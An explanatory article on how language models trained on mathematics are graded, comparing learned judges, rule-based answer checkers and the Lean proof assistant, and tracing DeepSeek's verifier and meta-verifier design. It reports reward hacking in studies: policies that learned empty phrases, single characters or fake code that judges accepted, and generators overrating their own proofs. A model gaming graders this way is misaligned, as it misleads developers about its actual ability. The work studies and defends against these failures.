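# Learned reward judges and formal proof checkers: where they disagree on mathematical reasoning

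## Two ways to grade a mathematical argument

A machine grader decides whether a solution to a mathematical problem is right. Developers of large language models rely on machine grading because they train their models on mathematics partly by trial and error. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the grader scores them, and a training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a lot of grading. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a fairly small model on about 144,000 questions with 64 attempts sampled for each, so one pass over the questions would produce about nine million attempts.

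Learned graders are neural networks that take an argument in ordinary mathematical language and return a score or a verdict. They can grade nearly any argument, but they can be wrong. Proof assistants such as Lean mechanically check every inference in a proof written in a formal language. They hardly ever make errors about the text they check, but someone has to write the argument in that language first and make sure the formal text means what the mathematician intended. When both kinds of grader assess work on the same problem, their verdicts sometimes differ.

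### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and the grader's mark is the reward. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, applies these terms to text. The policy's state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and its action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The reward usually comes only at the end, so a two-page proof may receive a single number, which the algorithm has to spread over every token.

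Many reasoning models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The policy writes a group of G attempts at one question, the grader gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and attempt i receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around that mean. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable. Suppose the group has eight attempts, of which one is right, and the grader gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the right attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight receive the same mark, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

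Dividing by the spread produces larger advantages for questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If four of the eight attempts had been right, each of those four would have received only +1. A lone accepted attempt at a hard question is therefore reinforced unusually strongly, and equally so whether or not the grader was correct to accept it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including its mistakes.

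### Graders that read ordinary mathematics

The simplest grader is a rule-based verifier. It extracts the final answer from an attempt, converts it to a standard notation and compares it with a reference answer, using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. Training a model with rewards from a mechanical check like this, from unit tests for programs or from a proof assistant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier can reject a correct answer because of its notation, for instance when the reference is "1/2" and the attempt ends in "0.5". It also ignores the reasoning, so an attempt in which two mistakes cancel gets full marks. It cannot grade a problem that asks for a proof, because there is no final answer to compare.

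A reward model is a neural network trained to produce a score. For general chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs and the network learns to predict which one they prefer. The DeepSeek researchers instead trained a network to predict whether an attempt's final answer was correct. A reward model may score an attempt once, at its end, or score every step, which makes it a process reward model. With step scores, *DeepSeekMath* computes a token's advantage by summing the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it, so a token gets credit for what it leads to. Step scores give the policy more to learn from, but reliable labels for them are hard to get. The DeepSeek researchers estimated that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known dataset of steps marked by trained people, were wrong. They also expected a reward model to become less reliable as the policy changed, so in some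 runs they kept retraining it on new attempts mixed with 10% of older data.

A model judge is a language model that reads a solution and grades it, often after writing out its reasons. It may be a general model prompted to grade or one trained for the purpose, and it may or may not be given a reference answer. Unlike a rule-based verifier, it can grade a proof. According to Gupta and Joshi, model-based graders tend to err by accepting wrong work, whereas answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct work. One exception in their survey was a reward model that, in one test, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

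### What Lean checks

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Its users rarely start from nothing, because they can draw on a shared library called mathlib. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports that mathlib held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026. A user imports what they need from the library, writes a statement and a proof, and has Lean check the proof.

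Take the theorem that any whole number times an even number is even. In words, the proof runs as follows. If n is even, then n = k + k for some k. So mn = m(k + k) = mk + mk, which is a number added to itself, and mn is even. In Lean it can look like this:

```lean
theorem product_even (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which says that for natural numbers m and n, if n is even (an assumption labeled h), then m * n is even. The lines after `by` are tactics, instructions that change the proof state, which is Lean's record of the available facts and open goals. The first tactic uses h to obtain a number k with n = k + k. The second supplies m * k as the number whose double is m * n, so the goal becomes m * n = m * k + m * k. The third replaces n with k + k in that goal, and `ring` finishes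 the proof by ordinary algebra.

Tactics can be long, complicated programs, and they can have bugs, but Lean's manual explains why these do not endanger the result. Each tactic has to produce a piece of a proof in Lean's small core language, and a separate program, the kernel, checks the finished proof. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel checks a theorem by working out what proposition the completed proof establishes and testing whether it matches the declared statement. The test is the same whether a person found the proof or a language model produced it after a thousand failed attempts.

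Lean lets users leave gaps in a proof. The word `sorry` closes any goal, and mathematicians use it to sketch a long proof before filling in the parts. Lean gives a warning and records the gap as an axiom, which is a statement assumed without proof. Users can also declare their own axioms, and from a false one they can derive anything. A grader that runs Lean on a file and looks only for error messages can therefore reward a proof with a gap.

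For this reason the manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The routine check is a pair of blue ticks beside a theorem in the editor, which appear even if the theorem depends on an earlier result that contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every axiom the proof depends on, directly or through other theorems. A clean result lists at most three axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, all part of Lean's standard logic. The next check, lean4checker, reruns the stored proofs through the kernel and so catches code that got a theorem past the kernel the first time.

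The strictest check is for proofs that may be deliberately deceptive, and Lean's manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. The user writes the statement in a trusted file. A program called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where hostile code can do no damage, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. Comparator also replays the proof through either the official kernel or an independently written one, or through both. Alternative kernels are easy to find. In November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs competing kernels on common tests, listed versions in Rust, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX.

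Even after all this, the user still relies on the soundness of Lean's logic, on the sandbox and the comparator, on the absence of a bug common to all the kernels in use, and on the trusted statement. If someone had mistakenly stated the theorem above as "2 * m * n is even", Lean would have accepted a proof just as readily, and the assumption about n would have been unnecessary. The meaning of a statement also depends on definitions elsewhere. The instructions for comparator on Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, allow a downloaded copy of mathlib only if the user trusts that nobody has tampered with its definitions, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns of look-alike characters that can hide a changed definition from a reader.

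When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies that the formal statement, under the definitions in the files, follows from the listed axioms by the rules of Lean's logic. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) add in *From Solvers to Research* that acceptance does not establish whether the statement captures the intended problem, or whether the result is new or important. Rothgang likewise tells mathematicians who hope to referee papers with certified proofs that they would still have to review the definitions.

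### False accepts, false rejects and rare successes

A false accept is a wrong solution that the grader marks as right, and a false reject is a right solution that it marks as wrong. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right, and recall is the share of right solutions that the grader accepts. Neither measure alone shows that a grader is useful, because a grader can get perfect recall by accepting everything, or perfect precision by accepting one correct solution and rejecting all others.

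Precision depends on the difficulty of the problems as well as on the grader. Suppose that 1% of a policy's attempts at hard problems are right, and that the grader accepts 90% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, the grader accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 90 of the 585 accepted attempts are right, a precision of about 15%. On easier problems, where half of all attempts are right, the same grader would have a precision of about 95%. To reach 90% on the hard problems, it would have to cut the share of wrong attempts it accepts from 5% to 0.1%.

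Real graders can do much worse than this invented one. Gupta and Joshi report that a model-based grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. If those rates held on problems where the policy succeeds 1% of the time, about one in forty rewarded attempts would be right.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can learn even when 85% of its rewards are mistaken, provided the mistakes are random, so that every wrong attempt is equally likely to be accepted. In the paper's analysis of GRPO, the average advantage of right attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. Here J, or Youden's index, is the acceptance rate for right attempts minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and σ is about 0.23. In a large group,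 the average advantage is then about +3.6 for a right attempt and −0.04 for a wrong one, because the many wrong attempts that the grader rejects outweigh the few that it accepts. As long as J is positive, random errors slow learning without reversing it. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs on deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy likewise rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The theory leaves out practical limits, though, and Gupta and Joshi note that with a fixed training budget, random errors can also lower final accuracy.

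Actual graders' errors tend to follow patterns. Suppose the 5% of wrong attempts that the grader accepts are those containing a phrase it always accepts. Precision is still 15% and J is still 0.85, but attempts with the phrase now receive about +4.0. That is more than right attempts receive on average, because the grader rejects one in ten of them. The phrase is also easier to learn than the mathematics. As the policy uses it more often, the grader accepts a larger share of wrong attempts, and the figures measured before training no longer hold.

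Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately produced this effect by planting faults in a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. In one version, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python". The policy began writing Python-like code followed by an invented output, and by the figures in Gupta and Joshi's survey it ended at 0.6% correct, against 85.6% with the sound checker. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it but still did mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A fault that made the checker reject correct answers in a certain format did little lasting harm, because the policy dropped the format and then learned normally. The false-accept rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would follow, and training could collapse even when that rate was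 very low. These were small models on a toy task, chosen because the true answer is always available for comparison. It usually isn't available for proofs in ordinary language, so a developer cannot tell from a rising reward whether the mathematics has improved.

### What a disagreement can mean

A model judge grades a written solution, while Lean checks a formal text that a person or a model has produced for the same problem. That text may be a translation of the solution (autoformalization), or it may prove the statement in a different way. The judge and Lean may therefore reach different verdicts and both be correct. The table lists the combinations.

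| | Lean accepts a formal proof | Lean has accepted no proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts the written solution** | Usually the solution is right. Both verdicts can still mislead, if the formal statement is not the intended one and the judge has missed an error. | The judge was fooled; or the solution is right, but nobody has found or translated a formal proof; or the formal statement is wrong in a way that makes it unprovable. |
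| **Judge rejects the written solution** | The statement is misformalized, so the proof settles a different problem; or the checker is at fault; or the proof is valid but unreadable, or its written version has gaps; or the judge is simply mistaken. | Usually the solution is wrong. It may also be a right one that the judge misread and nobody formalized. |

The two kinds of disagreement need to be investigated differently. When Lean has accepted a proof and the judge objects, there are few possible causes, and a person can check them in turn. Comparing the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem shows whether the statement is the intended one. Running a second kernel and listing the axioms tests the checker. Faults in the checker are rare, but *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that an effort to verify parts of the kernel had already exposed one soundness bug, which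 would let through a proof of something false. If neither check finds a problem, the theorem stands, and the judge's objection can only concern the written text. That objection may still be fair, because a list of tactics can pass the kernel without explaining anything to a mathematician. Jiang and colleagues mention an evaluation called First Proof that assesses correctness and exposition separately.

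When the judge accepts an argument but no Lean proof has been found, we can conclude much less. Asperti and colleagues stress that ordinary proofs, even careful ones, leave out a great deal of logical detail that a formal version has to supply. A translation may therefore fail because the library lacks a lemma or a name is mistyped. The search for a formal proof may also have run out of time. Lean can show that the judge was wrong only if someone formally proves the claim false, and this would not catch the common case in which the claim is true but the written argument for it is bad.

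## Checking final answers by rule and by model

Problems with a known final answer are the easiest to grade because the grader only has to decide whether the answer in the response is equivalent to the reference answer. The grader does not have to follow an argument, and nobody has to translate one into Lean. Rule-based verifiers and model judges both make mistakes in this comparison, and some judges accept responses that contain no answer.

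### How rules compare two answers

A rule-based verifier typically looks for the final answer in the box where the prompt told the policy to put it. It then removes spaces and formatting commands that do not affect the value, and compares what is left with the reference answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes one verifier that checks, in order, whether the two strings are identical, whether they are numbers that differ by no more than one part in 10,000, and whether an algebra package can show that the two expressions are equal.

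Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give an example of a correct answer that rules rejected. The problem gives sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10 for acute angles α and β, and asks for β. The reference answer is π/4 and the model answered 45°. The strings differ, and a program that drops the degree sign compares 45 with about 0.785. In another case, the reference answer was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4" and the model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is equal. A programmer can add a rule for each such case, but there are always other ways to write an answer. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), one team describes comparing several verifiers, partly by hand, before relying on Math-Verify, an open-source program from Hugging Face. The team still warned that Math-Verify can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several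 answers.

Xin tested four verifier configurations by rewriting 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection is an error. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two settings of the same library, Math-Verify, gave different verdicts on about half of them. Difficult notation caused few of the failures. With the library's default settings, 93.0% came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a period after the answer. Real models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for training. They do show that a reported benchmark score depends on settings that papers rarely state.

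The staged verifier's relative tolerance also caused false accepts. Once the reference answer reached 10,000, the verifier accepted every answer that was off by one. For a reference answer of 1,000,000, it would accept anything within 100.

### What rules cost in training

To measure error rates on real responses, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets and collected two model responses to each problem. OpenAI's general model GPT-4o labeled the 8,000 answers as right or wrong. In a separate check of 1,000 examples, its labels agreed closely with two human annotators' labels. On the responses of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three common rule-based verifiers had a precision of about 99% or more. Their average recall ranged from 86% to 93%, so they rejected 7% to 14% of right answers. On the hardest of the four sets, the simplest verifier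 rejected 22% of right answers. Recall was lower for stronger policies, which solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated to write down. On general science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi also reports an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected, in which 38.5% were right. This is a share of the rejections, not of all right answers, so it can be high even when the verifier rejects few right answers, provided that most answers are right. False rejections do real but limited harm, since correcting them during training raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

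Huang and colleagues tried to recover the lost answers with a hybrid verifier, in which a model judge checks only the answers that the rules reject. With a general reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters as the judge, average recall rose by about three points and precision stayed near 98%. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each grader. Its best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0 with rules alone and 57.3 with the hybrid. Using the hybrid added about a quarter to the training time.

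*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares the rule-based Math-Verify with 13 model verifiers on 168 test cases and also trains policies with both kinds of grader. A strong model verifier mattered most when the answers were hard to verify. Competition problems often have a plain number as the answer, so a model judge helps less there.

### A better judge that made training worse

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers, using about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

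When the judge graded a training run, the reward followed GPT-4o's marks for about 450 iterations. Then the reward shot up while GPT-4o's marks fell steeply. GPT-4o is itself a model judge and an imperfect measure of accuracy, but accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed too. The policy had learned to output a single character or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the judge accepted. Even the run's best checkpoint, at 55.6, was hardly better than training with rules alone. On a second training set, the best score was 55.5, against 58.7 with rules.

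Huang and colleagues then tested a range of judges with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. The fine-tuned judge accepted 35.0% of one kind, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. The original small model was also easy to fool, although no policy had exploited it in training, and the researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the fault. A training run without exploitation is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe to use with a stronger policy.

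One exception was xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasons. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of deceptive answer. In a training run with this judge, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks and accuracy kept rising. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge that writes reasons can be steered while it writes them, and that training on a plain yes-or-no decision may teach a model to ignore irrelevant text. The comparison included so few judges of this type that it is hard to tell whether the format or the particular training made the difference.

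### Responses with no mathematical content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same problem in a failed training run. Their judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from Alibaba. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, about 94% of its responses were just one stock phrase for introducing a solution, with no solution after it. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

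The researchers then tested other judges with ten such inputs. Some were only punctuation or a blank space, and the rest were short opening phrases in several languages. The questions came from five datasets, three of which were mathematical. Each judge saw the reference answer, and the standard prompt for general models included an instruction to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. The table shows the average share of these empty responses that each judge accepted, the highest share for any one input on any one dataset, and the judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a test with ordinary responses.

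| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one input | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
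| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

A developer can learn almost nothing about this weakness from a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses. Qwen2.5-72B and Multi-sub RM are about equally accurate on VerifyBench, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepts two thirds of the empty responses and Multi-sub RM accepts about one in a hundred. An ordinary test set contains few or no empty responses, so a judge can do well on it without having to reject one.

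Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge, Master-RM, to fix the problem. They started with 160,000 existing examples of graded responses and added 20,000 new ones. For each new example, they had a model write a solution, kept only the first sentence, and labeled it as a wrong answer. None of the ten test inputs appeared in the new examples. Master-RM had a false-accept rate of 0.0% on all three mathematical datasets and matched GPT-4o's agreement with human graders.

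The new examples account for only part of this result, however. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples, already accepted almost no empty responses on the mathematical datasets. The extra data helped mainly on general questions, where Multi-sub RM still accepted up to 11.5%. These rates also come from a fixed list of inputs, and a policy could find others during training.

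Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined a low false-accept rate with good agreement with GPT-4o, but the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large model tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own result, overlooking the response. Hiding the question, which should help if they are right, cut the 72-billion-parameter model's false-accept rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH set. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes was much less reliable, and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate on the grade-school problems from 12.8% to 87.6%.

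Whether the judge sees the question may also explain why Huang and colleagues found the same Qwen2.5-72B model hard to fool. It accepted at most 1.3% of the main kinds of deceptive answer in their tests. Their prompt for general models left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. Their fine-tuned judge did see the question, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason it was easy to fool. But xVerify also saw the question and was hard to fool, so showing a judge the question does not always have this effect.

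### Where the rates stand in 2026

Later work found that testing a judge on a fixed list of inputs understates the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched a judge's own likely outputs for weak points and found inputs with false-accept rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat this as an upper bound, because a policy might not produce such text. More realistic additions to a response succeeded 27.5% to 58% of the time with judges based on Llama, and at most 23% with those based on Qwen or Google's open Gemma models. When the judge used in training gave yes-or-no verdicts, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Using several judges gives limited benefit, since the errors of nine frontier models overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes.

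*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) helps explain why empty responses are so harmful. The experiment uses 64 questions and a checker that accepts the right answer and one wrong answer to each. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer while holding the overall false-accept rate fixed. A wrong answer that is accepted on only one question gets no reward on the others, where training can make it less likely. Roughly, a shared wrong answer spreads when the fraction of its uses that fall on questions that accept it is higher than the policy's rate of correct answers, so the policy can pick it up more easily when the problems are hard. Two checker repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

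By this account, an empty phrase that a judge accepts on nearly every question is far more dangerous than a tolerance that accepts one wrong number on each. A developer who can fix only some of a grader's faults should start with those that let the same wrong response pass on many questions, even if other faults are more common.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect comparison of final answers would reward bad arguments that reach the right answer. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 204 problems from competitions and the OpenMathReasoning training dataset, of which 146 require an answer and 58 a proof. They paired each problem with one solution from either QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, or DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained using rule-based rewards. Graduate students with competition experience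 decided whether every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, and different experts reviewed each annotation in three rounds.

On the 146 problems with an answer, the models gave the right one 117 times (80.1%), but only 58 solutions (39.7%) had sound reasoning, so about half of the right answers came from faulty arguments. On 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models found 13 right answers, and the annotators considered none of the arguments sound. The most common faults in the flawed solutions were logical fallacies (59.8%) and guesses (34.1%). The paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions that were flawed, but in its table that figure is the share of right OpenMathReasoning answers that had sound reasoning.

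One of the guesses concerns a function f on the real numbers with f(0) = 1008 and, for every x,

$$f(x+4)-f(x)\le 2(x+1), \qquad f(x+12)-f(x)\ge 6(x+5).$$

The problem asks for f(2016)/2016. The model's solution assumes that f is quadratic, f(x) = ax² + bx + c. Comparing coefficients in the two inequalities gives a = 1/4, with b ≤ −1/2 from the first and b ≥ −1/2 from the second. So b = −1/2, c = 1008 and f(2016) = 1,016,064. The resulting answer, 504, is correct, so a verifier that compares answers would give it full marks.

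The problem doesn't require f to be quadratic, though. The model's function plus sin(πx/2) also meets all the conditions, because the added term repeats every 4 units and is zero at x = 0. A valid proof applies the first inequality at x, x + 4 and x + 8 and adds the results, which gives f(x+12) − f(x) ≤ 6(x+5). Together with the second inequality, this makes the two sides equal for every x. Since 2016 is 168 × 12, adding up 168 such steps from f(0) gives 1,016,064. The model's solution contains none of this argument, and its method would fail on a similar problem where the added term mattered, such as one asking whether f(1) has a single possible value.

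Other estimates vary with the problems and the grader. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that 26.28% of the right answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model had flawed reasoning, in a sample of 2,000 responses that Claude graded. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tests stronger models on 32 deliberately difficult questions that a baseline model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning. The reasoning was wrong in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are not typical because of how the researchers chose the questions.

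Developers can try to filter out such responses by also grading the steps. *Beyond Correctness* used a process reward model to score the responses with right answers, and discarding the lower-scoring half removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. This was a modest gain over discarding half at random, which would have removed about 50%. Guo and colleagues asked model judges to find the flawed solutions in their own dataset, and measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. QwQ-32B scored 52.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3. A judge that rejected everything would score about 75 on the 146 problems with an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheaper model, improved from 75.9 to 82.8 when the prompt listed common kinds of error, and to 83.4 when the model also checked each step separately.

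## DeepSeek's change of mind about learned reward models

A flawed argument can reach a correct answer, so a developer who wants to reward good arguments needs a grader that evaluates the argument itself. In January 2025, DeepSeek presented a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, in which only fixed rules determined the rewards for mathematics. Ten months later, it released a proof-writing model that depended on a learned grader throughout its training.

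### Early history: trained verifiers from 2021 to 2023

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an influential early verifier, a network trained to predict whether a written solution is correct, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained it on GSM8K, a dataset they built of 8,500 grade-school problems. For each test problem, a language model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. This helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. But with more than about 400 solutions per problem, accuracy began to fall. The researchers attributed this to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, which are more likely to appear in a larger pool.

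Cobbe and colleagues labeled each solution by its final answer, which is called outcome supervision. Process supervision labels individual steps instead. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Both methods produced similar numbers of right answers, but sound reasoning required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their systems improved on the previous best results, reducing wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7% and the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

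Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision on the harder MATH problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The project produced PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for a majority vote.

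Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward model, because the policy changes in response to the model's scores. DeepSeek had already trained policies on learned rewards in *DeepSeekMath*, both for whole solutions and for steps. Its refusal to do so in 2025 was therefore also a change from its own earlier practice.

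### Rule-based rewards in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. For mathematics, it received an accuracy reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. An equally weighted format reward encouraged it to put its reasoning between designated tags. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question and trained for 10,400 steps. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

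The researchers gave two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks, whether to score outcomes or steps. They had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining the models would take a lot of computing power and complicate the whole process. Early in the project, they had tried process reward models and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's development, quotes and summarizes the reasons: steps in general reasoning were hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step was hard to judge, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

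The example of reward hacking that DeepSeek documented involved a reward model for general requests, not a grader of mathematics. DeepSeek trained this model on 66,000 pairs of responses to make R1 more useful for such requests. When a policy was trained on the model's scores, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. It also used a model judge outside reinforcement learning, where DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general model, compared some solutions with reference answers to select examples for R1 to imitate. The policy has less opportunity to exploit a judge that only selects examples.

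Later evidence supports the caution about process rewards. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained on the scores of a conventional process reward model learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that received high rewards. Replacing the original PRM800K labels with labels from a model trained without supervision eliminated this simple form of hacking. The unsupervised model itself could still be hacked in more elaborate ways, but this happened much later in training.

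DeepSeek's decision to use rule-based rewards limited what R1 could learn. Its mathematical training set had 26,000 problems whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations. The researchers left out proofs because they were hard to check for correctness. They called the lack of a reliable reward for such tasks an open problem and hoped that a robust reward model would eventually solve it.

### A verifier for written proofs

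In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) took up the excluded task of writing proofs. They argue that final-answer rewards cannot train a model to do this, because many theorems have no final answer and a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, as Guo and colleagues' annotators often found. Models trained on final answers also tended to call their own invalid proofs correct, so they could not simply grade themselves.

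The researchers first trained a verifier, a model judge that reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution. It lists any faults it finds and then gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof that justifies every step;
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

A proof that cites a result from a paper without proving it cannot score a 1. The verifier scores the whole proof, so nobody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, which was one of the difficulties DeepSeek had reported with process reward models.

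For training data, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs on the three-point scale.

The verifier learned from these scores by reinforcement learning. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

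$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|.$$

The format term is 1 if the output contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a proof 0, the verifier receives 1 for agreeing, 0.5 for treating the fatal error as minor, and 0 for accepting the proof as complete.

### Checking the checker

The verifier can earn this reward in full without finding the real error in a proof. Suppose a proof deserves a 0 because its third step divides by a number that may be zero. The verifier could miss this, report a nonexistent error in the fifth step, and still earn full reward for giving a 0. The false report matters because the model that writes the proofs will later use the verifier's comments to revise its work.

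Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with what they call meta-verification. Experts read the verifier's analyses and scored those on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these scores by checking whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verdict. The researchers then trained the verifier with the reward

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

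where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. Because the terms multiply, a correct verdict for an invented reason can now earn nothing. The improved verifier also trained on the experts' scores for analyses, so one model could do both jobs.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier produced both quality figures, and the verifier had just been trained to raise the meta-verifier's score. Some of the gain could therefore come from analyses that score higher with the meta-verifier without being better. The researchers give no matching quality figures from human experts and no figures for the accuracy of the proof scores.

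A low rate of invented faults is particularly valuable when a proof has to pass many checks. In the search that DeepSeek used for competition problems, a proof had to pass 64 analyses to count as finished. If each analysis of a sound proof had an independent 5% chance of containing an invented fault, only about 4% of sound proofs would pass all 64. If the chance were 0.5%, about 73% would pass.

Meta-verification protects much less against false accepts, because it examines only the faults that the verifier reports, not those the verifier misses. At this stage, only the experts' scores protected against missed faults.

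### Rewarding a generator for grading itself

The researchers next trained a generator, the policy that writes proofs, using the verifier as its reward model. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier easily found faults. They therefore made accurate self-assessment part of the reward. The prompt gives the generator the verifier's scoring rules and asks for a proof Y followed by a self-analysis Z, which ends in a score s′. With s now standing for the verifier's score of the proof, the reward is

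$$R = R_{\text{format}}(Y,Z)\,\bigl(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\bigr),$$

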